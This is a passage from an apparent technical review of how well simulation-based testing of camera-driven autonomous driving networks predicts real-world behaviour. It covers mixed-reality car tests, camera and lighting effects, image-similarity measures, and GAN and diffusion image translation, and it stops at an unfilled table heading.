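*Sim-on-Wheels*, a 2023 system in which a real car encounters virtual jaywalkers, is the closest full-size counterpart to the mixed-reality set-up. The car is a Polaris GEM e2, a two-seat electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour. The software estimates the lighting from the weather, location and time of day, and adds shadows to the virtual people and objects. It also compares their distance with depth measurements from a stereo camera, so that real objects can hide virtual people.

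The team tested two controllers in 40 variations of dangerous situations. One was a conventional system that detected obstacles in the images and planned when to stop. The other was a network that had learned from human drivers when to brake. The table shows the share of runs with a collision.

| Situation | Conventional system | Braking network |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle | 0% | 33% |
| Car running a red light | 0% | 33% |
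| Jaywalker in the open | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Jaywalker emerging from behind an object | 96% | 58% |

When a hidden jaywalker appeared, a human driver watching the altered images on a screen collided in 8% of the runs, so the collision was usually avoidable. The braking network tended to react late, which it had seldom done in the team's tests on recorded data. In both cases, a conventional program did the steering, so these results concern braking for obstacles, not steering from images.

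The team used only stationary obstacles to check whether virtual collisions predict real ones, comparing real objects with virtual copies in the same places. The conventional system stopped in time for both, but its stopping points differed by 1.09 metres on average. A near miss or light collision with a virtual object could therefore easily have the opposite outcome with a real one. Nobody could safely repeat the jaywalker tests with real people, though a soft dummy would have worked.

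Inserting the virtual objects also adds a delay that occurs neither in pure simulation nor in ordinary driving. This step took 72 to 98 milliseconds, which increased the total delay from camera to command by about 23 to 28%. The paper gives the increase as 18 to 21%, but those percentages are the step's share of the total delay. The conventional system drove at only 2 metres per second, so it travelled 14 to 20 centimetres during the step. At the car's top speed, it would travel about a metre.

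Other full-size tests put virtual traffic around a real car without using its camera. In *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019), an Audi A3 at the University of Michigan's Mcity track received the positions of virtual cars as radio messages. The *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration* has a real car move through virtual surroundings, so engineers don't have to build and check a model of the vehicle.

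The recent Michigan tests in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* used a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run, the Lincoln had a green light when a virtual car ran a red light. The Lincoln slowed down but still collided with the virtual car. The study reports crashes consistent with those in simulation, but it doesn't give the number of laps or crashes on the track, so readers cannot compare the rates. The researchers also produced camera images with the virtual cars drawn in, which they could have fed to the driving software instead of exact positions.

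The study also tested a Tesla Model 3 running its Full Self-Driving software against a dummy car and a dummy child on moving platforms. The Tesla relied on its own sensors and passed all ten tests. The study reports no simulated runs of the Tesla's software, so we can't tell from these tests whether a simulator would have predicted the result.

The newest systems mostly add more vehicles. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026) combined small robots with virtual cars in the CARLA driving simulator in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used up to 12 vehicles at once, and five were physical in one experiment. After two rounds of extra training on data from this mixed fleet, their control program performed about as well by its training measure as it had in simulation. The robots' view of their surroundings came from CARLA's simulated cameras and LiDAR, so this is vehicle-in-the-loop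 testing in the sense used above, despite the paper's title. The extra training can correct for how the robots move, but it can't show how the system would cope with real images. The paper's high success rates in rain and other bad weather can't show this either, because CARLA simulated the weather too.

Two other systems focus on connected vehicles. *Closed-Loop Hybrid Digital Twin Platform for Connected and Automated Vehicle Validation* (2026) describes a simulation that stays synchronized with a real car over a radio link. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a testbed where physical cars share the road with virtual ones, including one that a person drives from a simulator.

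In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues count 28 studies that use vehicle-in-the-loop testing on the road and 21 that use mixed reality. They warn that using physical equipment does not by itself show that a test matches reality, and they call for controlled experiments that trace how a difference in the sensor data affects the controller's behaviour and the test result. For full-size cars, most of the equipment already exists. A team could run the same camera-based controller in a simulator, then in a real car with simulated images, then with virtual pedestrians added to real camera images, and finally with a soft dummy like the one in the Tesla tests.

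## How rendering, lighting and camera hardware change a network's output

On the hard course in the 2025 scale-car study by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the camera network failed every run with simulated images and passed every run with mostly real ones. The simulated images probably caused the failures, but the experiment didn't identify what was wrong with them. A rendered image can differ from a photograph because of errors in the modelled scene, lens, sensor or image processing. Some researchers have changed these parts one at a time and measured the effect on a network's output.

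### From the scene to the lens

A renderer uses the light sources, the shapes of objects and a reflection model for each surface to calculate how much light reaches the camera. The reflection model gives the share of incoming light that leaves in each direction. Wet asphalt, for example, mirrors a headlight that dry asphalt would scatter. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) argue in *Camera simulation for robot simulation* that developers can fit such models to a few important objects, such as cars, but not to a whole environment with hundreds or thousands of objects. The sun's position determines where glare and shadows fall, including the vehicle's own shadow, which apparently caused TaxiNet's afternoon failures in X-Plane.

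Many simulators form the image with a pinhole camera, an ideal camera that lets in light through a single point. A pinhole image is perfectly sharp and keeps straight lines straight, but it stretches objects near its edges. An object at an angle θ to one side of the centre is stretched by a factor of 1/cos²θ in width and 1/cos θ in height. At the edge of an 80-degree field of view, where θ is 40 degrees, the object appears 1.7 times as wide and 1.3 times as tall as one of the same angular size at the centre. A real wide-angle lens stretches the edges less, but it bends straight lines, including lane markings.

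Lenses also darken the edges of an image. Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025), in *DiffPhysCam*, model this as

1 − y/x = G(1 − cos⁴θ),

where x is the brightness of a pixel before the effect, y is its brightness afterwards and G is a constant measured on the real camera. If G is 1, a pixel 40 degrees from the centre receives only 34% of the light it would otherwise get.

Their camera simulator adds this effect to a pinhole image, along with lens distortion and blur from imperfect focus, and the team calibrated it against a real camera. But it assumes a single lens, so it leaves out the flare and haze that appear when bright light bounces between a real camera's several lenses. Researchers therefore could not use it to test how flare from a low sun or oncoming headlights affects a network's output.

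### From the sensor to the network

The sensor collects light for a short time at each pixel. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the energy collected is proportional to

L · t · C² / N²,

where L is the brightness of the scene's lighting, t the exposure time, C the width of a pixel and N the aperture number, which is larger for a smaller opening. A camera with automatic exposure adjusts t, or amplifies the signal afterwards, as the light changes. This takes time, so a car leaving a tunnel may record several nearly white images before the camera adapts. A simulator without exposure control skips those images.

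Many sensors also read their rows of pixels one after another, which is called a rolling shutter. If reading the whole image takes 30 milliseconds and the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the camera turns 0.6 degrees between the first row and the last, so upright poles appear to lean in the image. A simulator that renders the whole image at a single instant does not reproduce this distortion.

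Noise comes partly from the light itself, because the number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly, by about √n when the average is n. The variation is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100, so dark images are noisier.

The camera's software then turns the sensor readings into a picture. Each pixel usually measures only red, green or blue, and the software estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. It may also correct the colour balance, adjust the contrast, remove noise and compress the image, which discards fine detail.

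Simulators still leave out many camera effects. Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) write in *VisionSIM* that a typical robotics simulator produces a sharp, noise-free image where a real camera might record heavy motion blur. Their simulator adds noise, motion blur and saturation (the point at which a pixel can't register any more light), but the modelled effects they list for ordinary colour cameras don't include rolling shutter or lens flare.

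### Which parts of the camera matter to a detector?

Adding every missing effect would be slow and expensive, so Elmquist and colleagues tried to find out which ones matter. They photographed red and green cones in an indoor lab with the camera of a 1:6-scale car, built a simulated copy of the lab and changed one part of the simulation at a time. A neural network drew a box around each cone and was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its boxes overlapped the true ones. They counted the simulation as realistic if the network scored about the same on simulated cones as on real cones in similar surroundings.

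For a network trained on real photographs, replacing the calibrated lens model with a pinhole camera had the largest effect, making the simulation much less realistic. Most other changes made little difference, including adding noise, simulating demosaicing and removing floor reflections.

Two simplifications slightly improved the match. One used a single simulated lamp instead of 20 that imitated the lab's ceiling lights. The other used a cruder lens model, which the team thinks may have made the cones narrower and so hidden errors in their shape. These small improvements suggest that errors in different parts of a simulator can cancel out, so correcting only one could make the overall match worse.

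Colour mattered more for training. The real camera's colour balance was uncorrected, which gave its photographs a colour cast that the standard simulation imitated. When the team instead trained a network on simulated images with correct colours, its scores in simulation predicted its scores on real photographs much less accurately.

How much colour matters probably depends on the task, since a network that has to tell red cones from green ones needs colour. Ul Haq and colleagues found that converting real road images to greyscale changed their three steering networks' predictions by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, so a modest colour cast would probably matter little to those networks.

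Elmquist and colleagues also compared street photographs from German cities with images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For a network trained on the photographs, matching the game images' colour balance to the photographs made them more realistic, while adding noise or lens distortion made them less so. The distortion result is weak evidence about the value of an accurate lens model, because the team applied the distortion of their lab camera rather than that of the camera that took the street photographs.

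The finding about noise may not hold at night. The added noise was about five times the level in the real images, but those images had very little, partly because the team had shrunk them, which averages noise away. The study also didn't test motion blur, rolling shutter, flare or compression. Using a neural network to make the simulated images look like photographs helped more than any of the camera changes. The same team examined this method in *Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics* (2022).

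### Changing the lamps instead of the pixels

Many tests of how a network responds to lighting alter only the finished image. In the Donkey Car experiment by Stocco's team, software brightened or darkened the images after the camera had taken them. Changing the light itself also affects exposure, noise, blur and shadows.

A digital filter that darkens a well-lit picture doesn't add the motion blur or noise that a real camera can produce in low light. If the light falls from 470 lux, roughly the level in a well-lit office, to 13 lux, the camera needs 36 times the exposure time to collect the same amount of light. An exposure of half a millisecond becomes 18 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 centimetres in that time instead of 0.7. If the camera keeps the exposure short and amplifies the signal instead, random variation in the light becomes about six times larger relative to the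 brightness of the image.

A filter also can't restore detail lost to saturation. If two surfaces are 1.2 and 1.8 times as bright as the sensor can record, both come out pure white. A filter that halves the image's brightness turns both the same grey, whereas halving the light that reaches the sensor would bring them to 60% and 90% of the maximum and keep them distinct.

Reway, Drechsler and colleagues compared real and simulated lighting in *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020). In a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, they placed a dummy cyclist in front of a car and a soft dummy car in the oncoming lane. They lit the hall at 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and also filled it with artificial fog that cut visibility to 20 metres. They then rebuilt the scene in the simulator CarMaker, with the virtual camera at the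 real camera's measured position and angle.

A network supplied with the car's computing platform marked the free space, the area into which the car could safely drive. The team calculated the share of truly free pixels that the network marked as free and the share of occupied pixels that it marked as occupied. The table gives the percentage difference between the real and simulated results.

| Condition | Free pixels correctly marked | Occupied pixels correctly marked |
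|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Night | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Fog | 335% | 0.6% |

Reway and colleagues conclude that simulated results can be sufficient for day and night but not for fog. A small average difference can still hide an important error, because a cyclist covers few pixels and missing one barely changes the average. In their example images, the network detected the real dummy cyclist at night but missed the simulated one. In daylight, it recognised the simulated bicycle but not its rider, and marked a vehicle on the kerb where there was none.

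The daytime result also doesn't cover sunlight. Direct sun gives around 100,000 lux, about 200 times as much as the hall's lamps, and produces much harder shadows and stronger glare.

The 335% difference for fog is hard to interpret. The paper says it used the real results as the reference and that the network found no free space in some simulated images. This suggests a lower score in simulation, but a score below the real one could differ from it by at most 100%. If the calculation used the simulated score as the reference, as it may have, the network correctly marked more than four times as much free space in real fog as in simulated fog, and the simulator was too pessimistic. If the paper's stated reference is right, the simulator was too optimistic, which is more dangerous. The small difference for occupied pixels doesn't show that the simulator is accurate, because a network that marks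 almost everything as occupied gets nearly all of those pixels right.

*Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms* (Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design with a mass-produced object detector, two simulators and rain as a fourth condition. In later work, Reway combined several measures of detection performance into one number, G, and compared two ways of feeding a simulated scene to real camera and radar equipment. One bypasses the sensor and supplies ready-made data. In the other, the sensor picks up the simulated scene, as when a camera films a screen.

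Using the whole sensor consistently narrowed the gap between simulated and real results, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the sensors. Some effects, such as flare from the sun, would still be missing because an ordinary screen is far too dim to reproduce them. Reway's simulated tests were mostly too pessimistic. He concludes that daytime tests could move to simulation, but that bad weather still requires better models or real drives.

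These experiments are useful because they changed the actual lighting and weather, but they measured detection, not driving. A closed-loop version would have the network drive the car while the lamps or the weather changed.

### How to measure the difference between images

Researchers use four main kinds of measure to compare simulated and real images.

| Measure | Examples | What it compares | Image pairs needed |
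|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | PSNR, SSIM | Brightness and local patterns at matching pixels | Closely aligned |
| Feature distance | LPIPS | Responses inside an image-recognition network | Closely aligned |
| Distribution distance | FID, KID | Statistics of two whole collections of images | None |
| Difference in network output | Difference in steering angle or detection score | Results of the network of interest | Matching or similar scenes |

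Pixel measures are simple but sensitive to alignment. PSNR, for example, is calculated from the average squared difference between pixels at the same position in two images. If a simulated lane marking is a few pixels out of place, PSNR can fall sharply even though a steering network may output almost the same angle.

Distribution distances avoid this problem by ignoring pairs altogether. The most common, FID, passes both collections through an image-recognition network and compares the resulting features:

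FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two collections can have the same averages and variation even if the network steers quite differently in individual simulated scenes than in their real counterparts, so a low FID does not show that a particular failure will transfer.

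*A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a newer measure of this kind, which compares the visual style of two image collections. It correctly ranks Virtual KITTI 2, a set of simulated driving images, as more realistic than its predecessor. The evidence for the measure is its agreement with human perception, but a network may respond to details that people don't notice.

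Measuring a network's output addresses a tester's question more directly, but it also depends on how well the images match. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), the Elmquist team rendered the same drive repeatedly, varying the camera's position by about 1 centimetre and its angle by about 1 degree. These changes noticeably altered the detection scores of individual cones. The team therefore preferred to compare the distributions of scores for groups of cones in similar surroundings, using the Wasserstein distance. For two groups of equal size, this distance is the average gap between scores of the same rank.

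Comparing the distributions of real and simulated scores is more stable than comparing scores cone by cone, but it can hide disagreements. Suppose two real cones score 0.9 and 0.7, and their simulated copies score 0.7 and 0.9. Each cone's score differs by 0.2, yet the distance between the distributions is zero. Comparing distributions is acceptable for estimating average performance, but it is not enough to confirm a simulated counterexample, which concerns one particular situation.

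With this method, Elmquist and colleagues found that a network trained on real photographs did almost equally well on real and simulated images of the lab, while a network trained on simulated images did much worse on the real ones. The same simulator can therefore be a good test for one network and a poor test for another. Training on real images doesn't always make a network work in simulation, since the steering network in the 2025 scale-car study also learned only from real images and still failed with simulated ones.

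Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, paired rocks in photographs of artificial lunar terrain with the same rocks in simulated images and averaged the difference in detection score. They tried a general-purpose reflection model and the Hapke model, which comes from planetary science. With a network trained on the photographs, the average difference was 0.23 for the general-purpose model and 0.32 for the Hapke model, so the specialised model was less realistic, at least for this network.

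The real and simulated rocks were not perfectly aligned, so some of the 0.23 may be due to misalignment rather than rendering. The study did not measure how much the scores would differ between two photographs taken from slightly different positions.

### Why similar images do not guarantee similar driving

The 2025 scale-car study shows that a score for image similarity can be a poor guide to driving performance. It compared 800 camera images from each kind of test and found the simulated images very unlike the real ones. Yet with images from that simulator, the network failed only on the hard course, where it had little room for error.

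Comparing steering angles helps, but errors on single images have the same limitation. Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 simulated drives and found stretches of real road with similar steering for 92 of them. They then calculated the difference between each network's average steering error on the real images and its average on the simulated ones.

| Network | Average difference | Pairs that differed by less than 2.5° |
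|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7° | 88 of 92 |
| Komanda | 0.6° | 89 of 92 |
| Chauffeur | 2.0° | 61 of 92 |

In all 31 pairs where Chauffeur's errors differed more, the error was larger on the simulated images. The team suggests this network may have become too dependent on the texture of real photographs.

The 2.5-degree limit is generous, because the team also treated an average error of 2.5 degrees as unacceptable. A network with an average error of 0.5 degrees on real images and 2.9 degrees on simulated ones would count as consistent, even though it would pass the test on real images and fail it on simulated ones. The calculation also leaves out the direction of the errors. If a network steered one degree too far left on every real image and one degree too far right on every simulated one, the difference would be zero, but the real and simulated cars would drift to opposite sides.

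Even identical steering errors on recorded images would not show how the car drives, because single-image tests miss many closed-loop failures. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared single-image and closed-loop tests on two networks, and the team later added a third. Average steering error and the car's greatest distance from the lane centre were weakly related, with a rank correlation below 0.5 for every network.

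In those tests, a large error on single images was at least a reliable warning of failure. There is no comparable evidence that any of the image-similarity scores predicts failure. In a 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of 235 studies reported more than one type of measure, such as image similarity together with driving behaviour or collisions. Even those 61 don't necessarily show that differences in the images caused differences in the driving.

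The newest camera simulators make such experiments easier to design but don't yet supply the missing evidence. Jungerman and colleagues separate the rendering of a scene from the simulation of the camera, so they can replay one rendered drive with many exposure or noise settings without rendering it again. This works only while the camera follows a fixed path, because once a setting changes the steering, the simulator has to render new images from the car's new position. The published case studies by Jungerman and colleagues are all open-loop, and Chen and colleagues demonstrated navigation with their calibrated camera only in simulation.

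Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat*. Some described moving tests into simulation to save time and money, but they still needed physical tests when the result depended on sensor effects or on how accurately the simulator reproduced the environment.

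## Making simulated images look real

Developers can train a neural network to make a simulator's finished images look like photographs, instead of correcting the simulated lights, lenses and noise one by one. Elmquist and colleagues found that this helped more than any of their changes to the simulated camera. It might also prevent false alarms like those on the hard course in the 2025 scale-car study.

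*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a driving network trained on real images strayed from its route by 28.0 centimetres on average in the digital twin of a miniature car's track. The error fell to 13.1 centimetres when a second network first made the simulated images look like photographs. The developers preferred this second network to two alternatives because it gave the lowest error. That is a risky way to choose a testing tool, because the twin should reproduce the physical car's error, however large it is. If the real car strays by 20 centimetres, a twin in which it strays by 13 understates the error by 7 centimetres.

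The developers trained their translator on 2,559 pairs of matching simulated and real images. Training can directly penalise a misplaced lane line by comparing the output with a photograph of the same view. But collecting the photographs and lining them up with the simulated views is hard for a whole city.

### Translation without matching pairs

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only two unmatched collections of images, such as simulated images and photographs. It trains four networks together. One generator, G, turns a simulated image x into something like a photograph, and the other, F, turns a photograph y into something like a simulated image. Two discriminators, one for each collection, learn to tell genuine images from generated ones, while the generators learn to produce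 images that the discriminators classify as genuine. Stocco's team used CycleGAN to help measure the position of their Donkey Car.

This alone would allow G to turn a simulated left-hand bend into a convincing photograph of some other road. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a requirement that translating an image and then translating it back should return the original. The cycle-consistency loss measures how far the two generators fall short of this:

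L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, and E is the average over a collection. As *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) sets out, the full objective is

L = L_GAN(G, D_Y) + L_GAN(F, D_X) + λL_cyc,

where D_Y is the discriminator for photographs, D_X is the one for simulated images, and λ is the weight of the cycle loss.

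A low loss does not guarantee that the translated image shows the same road. Suppose G swaps left and right in every image, and F swaps them back. The cycle loss is zero, and if the photographs contain as many left bends as right bends, the discriminator may be unable to detect the swap. But steering commands that were correct for the original images now have the wrong sign. Such an extreme error is unlikely in practice, but G could also move each lane line a few pixels to one side and F could move it back.

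Translation can also erase objects because they are rare. If many simulated test images show a pedestrian in front of the car but almost no training photographs do, a pedestrian is a clue that an image is a translation. The translator can then make the image more convincing by painting the pedestrian out. The cycle loss discourages this, but only weakly if the pedestrian covers few pixels. Falsification produces scenes that are rare in ordinary recordings, so a translator trained on ordinary driving may be least reliable on the most important test images.

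### Editing a frame with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text description. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of using such models to change the surroundings in a simulated frame while keeping the road.

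The first is instruction editing, in which the model receives the frame and a command such as "change season to autumn". One setting controls how closely the result follows the original frame, and another controls how strongly it follows the command. If the command has too much weight, the road may change along with the trees.

In inpainting, the simulator supplies a mask that marks every road pixel, and the model repaints only the rest. The road's shape and markings don't change, but the road may no longer match its surroundings, for example if the model paints a night scene around a road in midday light.

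The third method, inpainting with refinement, blends the two parts by adding some noise to the whole inpainted picture and then removing it. Because this step can alter the road, a model called ControlNet uses the outlines of objects in the original frame to keep the result close to the original shapes. With more noise, the model can blend the picture more thoroughly but can also change the road more.

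None of these methods changes how the car moves. A snowy picture does not make the simulated road slippery, so Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain from their tests.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction starts from a real drive instead of a simulated scene. One form, the neural radiance field (NeRF), is a network that gives the colour and density of the scene at any point in space. To compute a pixel, the software follows the line of sight from the camera, samples points along it and blends their colours:

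C = Σ Tᵢαᵢcᵢ, with Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

The i-th point has colour cᵢ and opacity αᵢ, and Tᵢ is the share of its light that passes through the points in front of it. Training adjusts the network until the computed images match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting uses the same blending formula but represents the scene as many coloured, semi-transparent blobs. It is much faster because it doesn't have to run a network at many points for every pixel.

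Once the software has rebuilt the scene, the virtual camera can leave the recorded path. If the controller steers half a metre to the left, the software renders the view from the new position, so a closed-loop test can use the textures and clutter of a real street. UniSim, for example, turns a single recorded drive into a closed-loop simulation with several sensors.

Baresi and colleagues object that neural simulators can produce false collisions because they have no physical model. This is a good argument against systems such as DriveGAN, which learn from data how the car moves, but it is weaker when only the images are generated and an ordinary vehicle model computes the motion. According to the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, VISTA 2.0 combines sensor data synthesised from real drives with simulated vehicle behaviour, and its developers also deployed it on a full-size vehicle.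 Deployment can show that a controller developed this way drives a real car, but not whether failures found in the simulator recur on the road.

Images reconstructed from a recording may get worse as a controller fails, because the recording shows the scene only from where the real car drove, and a failing controller steers away from that path. A smeared lane line could then turn a small deviation into a departure from the road. Testers could measure this effect by driving the same road twice, once in the centre of the lane and once near its edge. They would reconstruct the scene from the first drive, render it from the camera positions of the second, and compare the controller's steering on the rendered and real images. The recording also fixes the weather and the position of the sun, so testers would need to edit the scene further to vary the time of day, as in the TaxiNet simulations.

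### From stored images to the closed loop

The earliest tests translated stored images. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used UNIT, a relative of CycleGAN, to make real recordings of highway driving in fine weather look snowy or rainy. The team took the snow and rain from YouTube videos, using 1,000 frames of each after removing images that showed windscreen wipers. They then counted how often a steering network's output changed by more than a set angle.

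| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Oddly, every change of more than 10 degrees in Autumn's output in rain was also more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is less stable because it does not use earlier images, but they also describe its input as optical flow, the apparent motion between images. If UNIT drew the rain or the road texture differently from one frame to the next, it would create false motion across the image. The 5,279 cases may therefore result more from translating frames one at a time than from how Autumn handles rain.

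The team also assumed that the steering should stay the same in snow, and treated the network's own output on the original image as correct. They did not use recordings of real snow with matching steering angles, which could have shown whether the networks steer differently in real snow.

Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, tested three image translators on stored images and in the control loop during 100 BeamNG simulator scenarios. The translators took 0.05, 0.30 and 4.69 seconds per image. For lane keeping, however, the "real" images came from the Udacity Jungle dataset, which does not show the real world, so that part of the study tests translation from one artificial style to another.

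A simulator can pause while the translator works, as it did in the experiments by Baresi and colleagues, so a slow translator only makes the test longer. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real vehicle keeps moving. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during one translation. The translation times come from different computers and image sizes, so they allow only a rough comparison of the translators.

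| Method | Time per step | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Baresi and colleagues: CycleGAN, one camera | 0.012 s | 0.2 m |
| Baresi and colleagues: CycleGAN, three cameras | 0.082 s | 1.1 m |
| Baresi and colleagues: diffusion, one camera | 0.9–2.2 s | 12–30 m |
| Baresi and colleagues: diffusion, three cameras | 3.4–11.4 s | 47–158 m |
| Amini and Nejati: fastest translator | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
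| Amini and Nejati: slowest translator | 4.69 s | 65 m |

Baresi and colleagues sped up the image editing through distillation, training a small, fast network to imitate a large, slow one. For each new condition, they used a diffusion model to edit 2,000 simulated frames and trained a CycleGAN to reproduce the edits. A test that took 15.7 minutes without image editing took 16.0 minutes with the CycleGAN and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. Distillation also makes the images more consistent. A diffusion model may generate a different forest in each frame, so the controller would receive images in which the surroundings kept changing.

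### When the translator changes the road

Image translation can make a test record a false failure. If the translator replaces a simulated parked car with asphalt, a network that detects an empty road has interpreted the image correctly, but the test counts this as a failure because the simulator's records include the car. Translation can also hide a failure, for example by making a faint lane line clearer than it would be on a real road.

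An automated search makes false failures of this kind more likely. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2025), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, searched for positions and headings of a car in the AirSim simulator at which a road-scene network performs badly. The simulator produces a map that labels each pixel as road, car, building and so on, and a translator trained on photographs of European cities turns the map into a realistic street scene. The network under test then has to work out the labels from the scene. Its score is the overlap between the car pixels it finds and the car pixels in the map:

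overlap = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of car pixels it finds correctly, FP the number it reports wrongly and FN the number it misses.

If the translator leaves out the only car and the network reports none, there are no true positives and the score is zero. A real mistake by the network, such as missing half of a visible car, scores higher. Since the search looks for low scores, it may favour the translator's mistakes over the network's. Attaoui and colleagues discard scenes with no cars, but they count the cars in the map, not in the translated picture. They acknowledge that only a person can tell whether a picture matches its map, and they approximate that judgement with rules based on differences in the network's performance. The drawback is that the performance of the network under test then affects which tests count as valid.

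The study reports that searching with translated images found more varied scenes with very poor results than searching without translation, and it recommends always including a translator. That count depends on how well the filter removes mismatched pictures. Retraining the network on the generated images raised its accuracy by 8 percentage points, which is more persuasive because such a gain would be unlikely if most of the images had the wrong labels.

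Developers can also try to prevent content errors during training. *GANtruth* (2018) describes a translator trained using a second network that estimates labels from each translated image. Training penalizes the translator when these labels differ from the simulator's. This makes the translator less likely to remove a car, but only if the second network would detect that the car was missing.

### How often does the content change?

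Baresi and colleagues checked each edited frame automatically. A separate network marked the road in the original and edited frames. The two road shapes were then compared using a score called OC-TSS, on which 1 is a perfect match. Frames that scored below 0.9 had to be generated again. The check rejected about 48% of frames from instruction editing, 12% from inpainting with refinement and less than 1% from inpainting alone.

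To test the check, the team showed people 108 pairs of original and edited frames and asked whether the road was the same in each pair. At least two-thirds of participants agreed on 87 pairs.

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepted the frame** | 48 | 3 |
| **Check rejected the frame** | 16 | 20 |

The paper's headline error rate of 3% is 3 out of all 87 pairs. It depends on the survey's design, which deliberately included equal numbers of accepted and rejected frames. A tester needs to know what share of accepted frames are wrong, which is 3 out of 51, or 6% (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16%). At that rate, a test of 2,000 frames would contain about 120 with a changed road. The check also rejected 16 frames in which people saw no change, so the rejection rates are not direct counts of content errors. If the survey's overall proportions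 applied to instruction editing, about 30% of the frames it produces would show a different road.

In contrast, Amini and Nejati checked a sample of translated images by hand and found all of them valid. Their translators carried images from one fixed style to another, which probably allows fewer invented details than a written command does. But even if people inspect 100 images and find no fault, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or one faulty image every 1.7 seconds at 20 images a second.

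The check by Baresi and colleagues also compares only the shape of the road. Lane markings lie inside that shape, so the translator could erase or move one without lowering the score. The team chose the 0.9 threshold by looking at 150 images of straight roads, left turns and right turns. It is therefore suitable for detecting a road that bends the wrong way, but perhaps not one that has become slightly narrower.

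Other checks can miss similar errors. The conference version of DeepRoad, by Zhang and colleagues, uses features from an image-recognition network to measure how much an image differs from the training images. This can flag an image that looks strange, but an ordinary picture of the wrong road would pass.

### What the 600 simulated failures show

Baresi and colleagues used the distilled translators to run 108 closed-loop simulations across four lane-keeping networks, nine conditions and the three editing methods. These produced 600 failures (collisions and departures from the lane), compared with 31 under the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions. The table groups the 600 failures by how far the edited conditions were from the networks' training images.

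| Editing method | Familiar conditions | Intermediate | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction editing. People rated its images the least realistic among the three methods, and the automatic check rejected them most often. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks. Instruction editing may therefore also produce the most false alarms, so the number of failures found is a poor measure of which method is best.

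The failures from inpainting look more credible, because the diffusion model changed only the road's surroundings. A lane-keeping network that leaves its lane because the background has become a forest has a real weakness. But the simulations used the distilled CycleGAN, which processes the whole image and so could have changed the road too. The survey of 108 pairs can't show whether it did, because it covered the diffusion models' images and not the CycleGAN's.

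Testers could check in the simulator whether a run failed because the image translator changed the road. They could repeat each failed run with the original road pixels copied back into every translated frame. If the car still left the lane, a changed road could not be the cause. If it stayed in the lane, testers would need to examine what the translator had done to the road.

The team found one sign that the images were useful. After further training on a mixture of original and edited images, the four networks had 35% fewer failures on average in the simulator's own conditions, and 82% fewer in fog, the best case. Those conditions didn't involve the translator, so the networks must have learned something beyond its quirks.

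The researchers also tried the method in CARLA with InterFuser, a system that uses three cameras and LiDAR. With the original images, InterFuser ran no red lights and hit no vehicles, but with translated ones it ran 25 red lights and had 3 collisions. Here the check also covered traffic lights, vehicles, pedestrians and signs. But it compares shapes, so it might accept a traffic light that kept its outline but lost its red colour. Inspecting the 25 cases for this would be quick.

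### Which failures did researchers check in the real world?

In each of these studies, the evidence for a failure comes from a simulator, from its labels or from the network itself.

| Study | What counted as a failure | Judged against |
|---|---|---|
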